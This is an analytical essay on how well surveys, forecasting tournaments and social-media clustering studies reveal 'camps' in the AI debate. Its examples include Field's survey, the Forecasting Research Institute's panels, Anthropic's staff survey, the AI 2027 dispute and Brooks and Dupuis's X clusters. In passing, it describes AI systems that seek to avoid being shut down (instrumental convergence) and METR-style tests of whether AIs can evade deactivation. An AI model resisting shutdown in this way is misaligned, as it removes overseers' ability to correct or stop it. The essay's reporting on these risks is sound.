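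Correlated answers do not show that people fall into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, but most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. To find camps, Field would have had to group respondents by all their answers and check whether many fell between the two viewpoints.

The published totals show that some respondents combined a belief from the "tool" cluster with one from the "agent" cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20 percent of the sample must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, since someone can think the danger is real but smaller than its loudest advocates claim.

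Safety researchers' average support for the moral standing of AI systems was a full point higher than academics', although Field reports that support was similar across occupations.

The choice of statements limited which camps could appear. Field took them from 42 interviews in which another researcher had presented AI experts with standard arguments about existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the main objections and turned the nine most common into statements. None of the statements is about bias, working conditions or the power of AI companies, so the survey could not detect an AI ethics camp. Some respondents raised these subjects anyway. One described the most pressing current risk as "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another mentioned slow harms such as inequality. People like this could easily look the same as accelerationists in their responses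 to Field's nine statements.

The survey's best evidence of sorting concerns policy. Field asked when people should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible. Respondents who answered "soon" gave statement 6, about turning AIs off, an average rating of 3.4, while those who answered "never" gave it 1.8. A factual belief about control seems to predict a policy preference. But most safety researchers wanted a middle option, AGI "eventually, but not soon".

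### Does unfamiliarity explain the skepticism?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four terms from the AI safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being shut down. Only 21 percent said they knew at least a fair amount about it. The survey's summary describes this group as everyone who had "heard of" the term, but 37 percent said they knew at least a little about it.

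People who knew the literature were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear advanced AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers also know these terms from their jobs, so part of the pattern reflects the difference between occupations. The correlations are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

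In a small experiment within the survey, each participant read a short text, either one of three warnings about powerful technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, one might expect a good summary to change opinions somewhat. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only about 22 people per text finished the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

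### What survived eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, had already tested much longer exposure to the other side's arguments. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover. It published the results in 2024.

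Eleven participants were "concerned" domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two domain experts. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

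| | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also did not expect events before 2030 to settle much. They looked for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together, and one of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and avoid being deactivated. The institute estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about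 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An invented example helps explain why. A concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent. Both think there is a 20 percent chance that evaluators will find such an AI. If evaluators find one, the concerned forecaster will go up to 41 percent and the skeptic to 3 percent. If they don't, the forecasts will fall to 21 and 0.5 percent. The gap, now 24 points, would grow to 38 in the first case and shrink to 20.5 in the second, so its probability-weighted average is still 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 20.5 = 24. New evidence moves both people in the same direction, so they cannot expect it to narrow the gap unless they disagree about what the evidence will be.

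The remaining disagreements were mostly about the longer term. The groups differed on how soon AI would greatly surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

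The groups' forecasts for a thousand-year period were much closer than their forecasts for 2100. The longer-term forecasts covered a wider range of disasters, including major declines in population or well-being. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance of such an outcome, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent.

Because the institute chose people for their opposing views, the study cannot show how common either view is or how many experts hold something in between. It provides stronger evidence that reasonable people can understand each other and still disagree. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, which suggests that people's communities help keep their opinions from changing.

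### Superforecasters and experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a larger panel that repeatedly answers questions about AI. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercially available system that could beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming most panelists do agree by then, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

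These dates are predictions about what the panelists will say, and their answers could lag behind the technology. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the difference matters enough that the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

In 2023, most of the skeptics were superforecasters, but on this panel they no longer looked more cautious than the experts about the speed of progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80 percent reliability in 2028 on software tasks that take people eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Expecting fast progress is a separate opinion from expecting harm, and the superforecasters were also the most hopeful group. About 70 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States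 over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

The panel also tracked how the same people's views changed. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expert rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups narrowed, though about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

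### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People often treat AI companies' employees as a camp with its own view of the future. Anthropic tested this by asking its staff and the public mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do. It says the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026.

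More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Some of this gap must come from differences between their jobs, since a programmer and a nurse could agree about everything AI will be able to do and still give very different answers. The question about a Nobel-level discovery does not depend on the respondent's job, so it is better evidence that the groups have different expectations of AI.

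Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. Sacher and colleagues also entered the answers into an economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4 percent in 2030, while the median staff member's implied 17.1 percent. According to the summary, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this difference.

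This may reflect experience, since Anthropic's staff use the most capable models every day. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. But people who already expected rapid progress had more reason to join Anthropic, and its employees benefit if the company succeeds. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the public could answer "don't know" and the staff could not. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them.

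Public opinion may also be changing quickly. When the polling company repeated the survey in September, 44 percent of US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39 percent.

### Facts and values

Most questions in these surveys are about facts, though nobody can check some of the answers yet. The table separates these factual questions from those that more evidence alone could not settle.

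| Question | Type of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Can people always turn off an AI that behaves badly? | Fact |
| When will AI outperform most professionals? | Fact |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Fact |
| Do AI systems have welfare that people should care about? | Fact about whether they have experiences, value about how much those experiences count |
| How much risk of catastrophe would justify delaying AI's benefits? | Value |
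| Should harm to people today take priority over a possible future disaster? | Value |

Surveys of experts have concentrated on factual questions, so they provide little evidence on whether the camps have different values. The 2023 forecasting project offers a few clues. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. These skeptics' forecasts would put them far from the concerned group, but they might support the same precautions.

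The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* shows a similar pattern. Pew, which polled the public in August 2024, found that experts and the public differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two groups of writers with opposing forecasts have tried to find out exactly where they disagree. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

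That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why a "middle ground" between the two views was hard to find. They also thought people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

In November 2025, authors from both teams nevertheless published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when such a system will exist. Although they did not settle on a date, they also agreed that researchers had not solved alignment, that AI companies should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company.

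The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts several times. The scenario's title gave the year the team considered most likely for AGI, though they thought it would probably arrive later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

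The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's dates only slightly earlier.

The largest change came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The team, which had presented the original scenario as a prediction and not a recommendation, called in November for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

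Narayanan's position has changed less. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but argued that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Because of this exception, Narayanan could change position without giving up the original argument if AI does begin to improve itself rapidly.

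The two sides now argue about more specific steps in a chain of events. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence make one claim about AI's direction and another about its speed and scale. A person can accept that AI will eventually automate AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years or transform the world soon afterwards.

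Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies a similar distinction to the November forecast. METR's report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it does not show that an AI that excels at this research would quickly become better than every expert at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect quickly. Lifland's team and Tadepalli could agree about everything METR measured and still disagree about superintelligence. Evidence about how well research-trained systems learn other kinds of work would help resolve that disagreement more than another measurement of how fast they do research.

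## Camps found in social media data

Surveys reach only the people who agree to answer them. Researchers can also look for camps on social media, where many people argue about AI in public and leave a record of whom they follow, what they repost and what they write. A computer can group similar accounts without anyone naming the camps in advance. But researchers still have to choose the platform, the accounts, the measure of similarity and often the number of groups, and each choice affects the result.

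### From 50 accounts to five clusters

Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, mapped the people who discuss AI on X. Brooks started with about 50 hand-picked accounts that seemed "firmly focused on high quality AI discourse". Data on who follows whom led to more accounts, which Brooks ranked with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of account i is:

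r(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ r(j)/f(j)

The sum covers every account j that follows i, and f(j) is the number of accounts j follows. N is the total number of accounts, and d is usually 0.85. Each account divides most of its score among the accounts it follows, so a follow counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring account that follows few others.

A language model also read up to 1,000 posts from each account and scored how relevant they were to AI. Brooks removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then collected about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts, all from March 2023 or later. A language model summarized each person's views on AI, and Brooks used the summaries to sort the accounts into five clusters.

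| Cluster | Core claim | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years away and could be catastrophic, but good engineering and institutions can make it safe | Tests for dangerous abilities, audits, interpretability |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence would kill everyone by default | An international moratorium, public campaigns |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power and data will lead to AGI, and developers can solve safety problems along the way | Huge data centers, rapid product releases |
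| Open Source Democratizers | It is dangerous for a few closed laboratories to hold so much power | Downloadable models, rules for uses of AI instead of the technology |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models lack basic parts of intelligence, and present harms deserve more attention | Tougher tests, hybrid designs, accountability for algorithms |

Several of these clusters resemble camps in the press guides, and the first two also match the dispute within AI safety over whether to build or halt. These similarities are some evidence that the guides describe real differences, but they aren't independent of the guides. Language models learn from text that includes articles about doomers and accelerationists, so a model summarizing someone's opinions may use those categories even where the posts don't fit them well.

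### What the seeds and summaries decide

PageRank measures a person's standing among people connected to the starting accounts. If those 50 accounts had belonged to illustrators and union organizers, the list of important people would have been different. Brooks and Dupuis also ranked the AI-related websites that people in their material linked to most. The top 30 include the Alignment Forum, METR, *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy, but no organization devoted mainly to AI ethics. The ranking also uses posts from LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Substack, so it only suggests which way the X network leans.

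The filters narrow the map further. An artist who mostly posts drawings and occasionally objects to scraping would get a low relevance score, however strongly they felt about AI. The follower limit excludes Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, whose many posts would have been a useful check on the press guides' labels.

By contrast, Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes a list of 1,000 people in AI, also built from the follow network on X, with Altman at the top. Excluding celebrities makes sense for someone looking for specialists, but it removes many of the people the public associates with each camp.

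The summaries also cover very different lengths of time. Someone who posts 20 times a day reaches the limit of 1,000 posts in 50 days, while someone who posts once a day takes almost three years. If a forecaster changed position during the period covered, the summary might mix the old view with the new one.

A single summary can also hide mixed opinions. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 speaker-episode pairs, then labeled each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on every topic it covered. Of the 1,047 conclusions that covered more than one topic, 174, or about one in six, had different labels for different topics. For example, one speaker thought the current risks came from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from systems that are too capable, a view that is optimistic about extinction but pessimistic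 about reliability.

Dana, the invented model tester, would be hard to place. Her job fits the Pragmatic Safety Establishment, her forecast fits the High P(doom)ers, and her concern for people harmed by biased systems fits the Paradigm Skeptics. Brooks's method would assign her to one cluster, and a reader of that cluster's description would attribute several opinions to her that she doesn't hold. If she were placed among the High P(doom)ers, for example, the reader would assume she wanted a moratorium.

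### Why five clusters?

Many clustering programs place each account at a point in space, so that similar accounts are close together, and then look for groups that minimize:

W = Σ |x − c|²

Here x is an account's position and c is the center of its cluster. Allowing more clusters never raises the lowest possible W, which reaches zero when every account has its own cluster. A low W therefore can't show how many camps exist.

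Researchers choose the number of groups in several ways. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), which grouped people's definitions of AI, used the elbow method, which involves plotting W against the number of clusters and stopping where the curve bends, because further clusters add little. The study used four clusters. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) chose the grouping that gave the shortest combined description of the groups and the links between accounts. An extra group has to shorten the description of the links by more than it lengthens the description of the groups. They allowed up to five groups and found two among the people discussing AI.

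Brooks reports having "ended up with 5 main groups" but doesn't explain why. Five may be a convenient number for readers, but the analysis doesn't show that there are five camps. Someone could test the grouping by repeating the analysis with four or six clusters, different starting accounts and another language model, then checking whether the same people stayed together.

### Why ethics researchers and technical skeptics share a cluster

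The Paradigm Skeptics include people who want new AI designs, roboticists who think intelligence needs a body, and people who study biased algorithms and exploited workers. One possible reason is that few ethics researchers were in the sample. In the kind of clustering described above, merging two groups raises W by:

(n₁ × n₂)/(n₁ + n₂) × D²

The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and D is the distance between their centers. Suppose a sample has 10 ethics researchers and 100 technical skeptics. Merging them adds about 9 × D². The sample also has 200 safety researchers who form two equal groups a distance E apart, and merging those adds 50 × E². If the program can keep only one of these pairs separate, it will keep the two safety groups separate whenever E is more than about 0.43 × D. The ethics researchers could be twice as far from the skeptics as the two safety groups are from each other and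 still be merged with the skeptics. Brooks doesn't name the clustering method, so this may not be what happened, but small groups are often merged into larger ones this way.

*VET* (Morris, 2026) proposes sorting what people say about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, which roughly means whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading. Ethics researchers and technical skeptics often agree on effectiveness and trajectory, since both tend to think that companies exaggerate what AI can do and that AGI isn't close. They may differ on valence. A scientist who considers language models a dead end can be enthusiastic about AI built some other way, while an ethics researcher may object to a product, such as police facial recognition, more strongly if it works well.

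People who map the debate by hand have made the same choice. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* puts Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing language models, in the same group as Timnit Gebru. This grouping is reasonable for predicting who will dismiss a forecast of imminent superintelligence, but less useful for predicting what someone thinks the government should do about data labelers' wages.

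### Bluesky and Truth Social

Dupuis compared two platforms outside the AI safety community, Bluesky on the left and Donald Trump's Truth Social on the right. Each has about 2 million daily users. Searches for AI-related keywords found about 500,000 posts on Bluesky and 70,000 on Truth Social. Dupuis filtered out posts that weren't about AI as a technology, then had GPT-5 extract claims from 10,000 posts per platform.

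Brooks and Dupuis reported that 64 percent of Bluesky claims and 15 percent of Truth Social claims were "very negative" about AI, but these figures are probably mislabeled. A reader, Jonny Spicer, noted that the chart seemed to show 64 percent of Bluesky claims as somewhat negative and 15 percent as very negative, and that Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. If Spicer read the chart correctly, about 79 percent of Bluesky claims were negative to some degree. Dupuis agreed that the discrepancy was worth pointing out, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", and expressed more confidence in the finding that Bluesky had almost no positive claims.

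Users of the two platforms disagreed about how capable AI is. Bluesky users mostly dismissed it as hype and ridiculed fears about superintelligence, while some Truth Social users cited Eliezer Yudkowsky and *AI 2027* in good faith. But users of both distrusted technology billionaires, feared surveillance by governments and companies, and worried about deepfakes. Similar concerns brought Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren together against the moratorium on state AI laws.

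GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement, but these totals don't measure how often the platforms agree, because many points repeat one another. The points also come from only 3,460 posts on 30 topics that were popular on both platforms, so anything that only one side talks about is missing. Dupuis also warned that the model sometimes misread jokes and sarcasm, citing a post as support for the opposite of what its author meant. The wider range of opinion on Truth Social may have come partly from heavier filtering of the larger Bluesky collection.

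### Other maps of Bluesky

Accelerationists favor X, and the coalition that Justen calls "Bluesky AI" favors Bluesky, so a map of one platform will overcount some camps and miss others. Even maps of the same platform differ, as the table shows.

| Map | Platform | What it groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Dupuis | X | About 740 accounts, by summaries of their posts | 5 |
| Huynh and colleagues | Bluesky | Accounts on lists that users made, by the lists' names and descriptions | 6 |
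| AI Weekly's atlas | Bluesky | 1,978 accounts | 7 |
| Salloum and colleagues | Bluesky | People discussing AI, by stance | 3 |
| Salloum and colleagues | Bluesky | People discussing AI, by who reposts whom | 2 |

Some studies group posts instead of people. *what does reddit actually talk about when it discusses ai* found 23 clusters in 6,374 Reddit posts from early 2026. One person can post in several clusters, so the clusters are closer to subjects than to camps.

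*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) began with starter packs, lists of accounts that a user can follow with one click. It sorted the packs into six groups: AI research, general AI topics, activists for AI, activists against AI, artists who use AI and artists who reject it. Between 84 and 90 percent of the activists appeared in only one group. But *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2025) points out that the creator of a pack can add people without asking them, so some people may be in the anti-AI group only because someone else thought they belonged there. The packs also favor prominent accounts.

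Huynh and colleagues then measured what share of each group posted about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release caused technology stocks to fall in January 2025. About 20 percent of the pro-AI activists mentioned it, as did 16 percent of the anti-AI activists. Among the artists who reject AI, the largest of the six groups, only 1.2 percent did. A researcher who collected accounts by searching for "DeepSeek" would find both kinds of activist but miss nearly all of those artists. A search for image generators might find more of them.

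Salloum and colleagues used a language model to judge each user's stance from up to ten posts the user had written or reposted between December 2024 and May 2025. On AI, 72 percent were neutral, 27 percent were on one side, presumably the critical one, and 2 percent were on the other. Dupuis found the platform overwhelmingly negative. The results seem to conflict because Dupuis counted claims, which gave more weight to people who complained often, while Salloum and colleagues counted people. Their model also often labeled someone neutral for sharing a plain headline. Both studies found very little enthusiasm for AI.

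### Following, reposting and agreeing

People often follow accounts they disagree with. A halt advocate may follow Marc Andreessen to find out what accelerationists are planning, and a journalist may follow people on all sides. Many follows reflect work or hobbies. For example, people who make data visualizations appear near cartographers and Brazilian software developers on the map of 3.4 million Bluesky users described in FlowingData's *network map of bluesky users* (2026).

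Starter packs make a follow even weaker evidence. Balduf and colleagues estimate that the packs accounted for about 20 percent of all follows on Bluesky by the end of 2024, and up to 43 percent on some days. Someone who follows a pack of 100 AI researchers with one click creates 100 links in the network, possibly without having read anything by most of them.

Follows carry some information about opinions. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (2026) found that people were more like-minded in networks of follows than in networks of replies, where opponents often argue. The pattern was strongest on the most polarized issues. A cluster of follows is therefore reasonable evidence of a group's average opinion but weak evidence of any one member's.

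Many researchers prefer reposts, which they treat as endorsements. *Conflicting narratives and polarization on social media* (2025) argues that a repost network with two clusters can serve as an opinion poll. That works only if opinion separates the clusters. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that the five largest repost communities formed mainly around language and type of content. Two were political, one mostly in English and the other mostly in German, and both leaned left, so language may have separated their members more than politics did.

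Because Salloum and colleagues grouped people both by stance and by reposts, their results can test whether the two kinds of group match. They measured separation with an index that is roughly:

(w − b)/(w + b)

Here w is the density of links within groups and b is the density of links between them. The two repost groups in the AI discussion scored 0.94, which means links were about 32 times as dense within the groups as between them. Yet most people in both groups were neutral about AI, 93 percent in one and 70 percent in the other. The score was also high partly because the program had searched for groups with many internal links. When Salloum and colleagues grouped people by stance instead, the score was 0.59, which means links were about four times as dense within groups as between them. People with opposing views on AI tended to repost different accounts, but much of the separation between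 the two repost groups must have had some other cause.
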